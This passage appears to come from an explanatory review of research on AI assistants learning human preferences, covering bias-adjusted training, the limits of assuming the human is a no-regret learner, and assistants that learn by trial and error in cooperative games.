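Horter and colleagues generated training data in which the biased answer won three out of four comparisons. Models trained with the adjusted β preferred biased answers significantly less often than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, the biased choices were simulated, and a judge that can recognise a known fallacy may not be able to tell whether someone is teaching.

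Very weak assumptions about the person also limit what an observer can learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that their average shortfall from the best fixed behaviour shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can then learn which action the person prefers in each state but nothing about how strongly they prefer it. That isn't enough in the office-supplies game, where people with θ = 0.52 and θ = 0.9 both prefer paperclips, but the first is better off with 50 of each item and the second with 90 paperclips.

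An assistant that sees the reward can learn by trial and error, without a model of the human. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that their 63 per cent guarantee holds for any assistant algorithm that follows a changing target at the best possible rate, provided the human follows the matching algorithm. In the building game, such an assistant would spoil some shapes while it learned, but it would settle on answering "side" with "top" for a literal human and with "side" for a pedagogic one, without having to work out which it faces.
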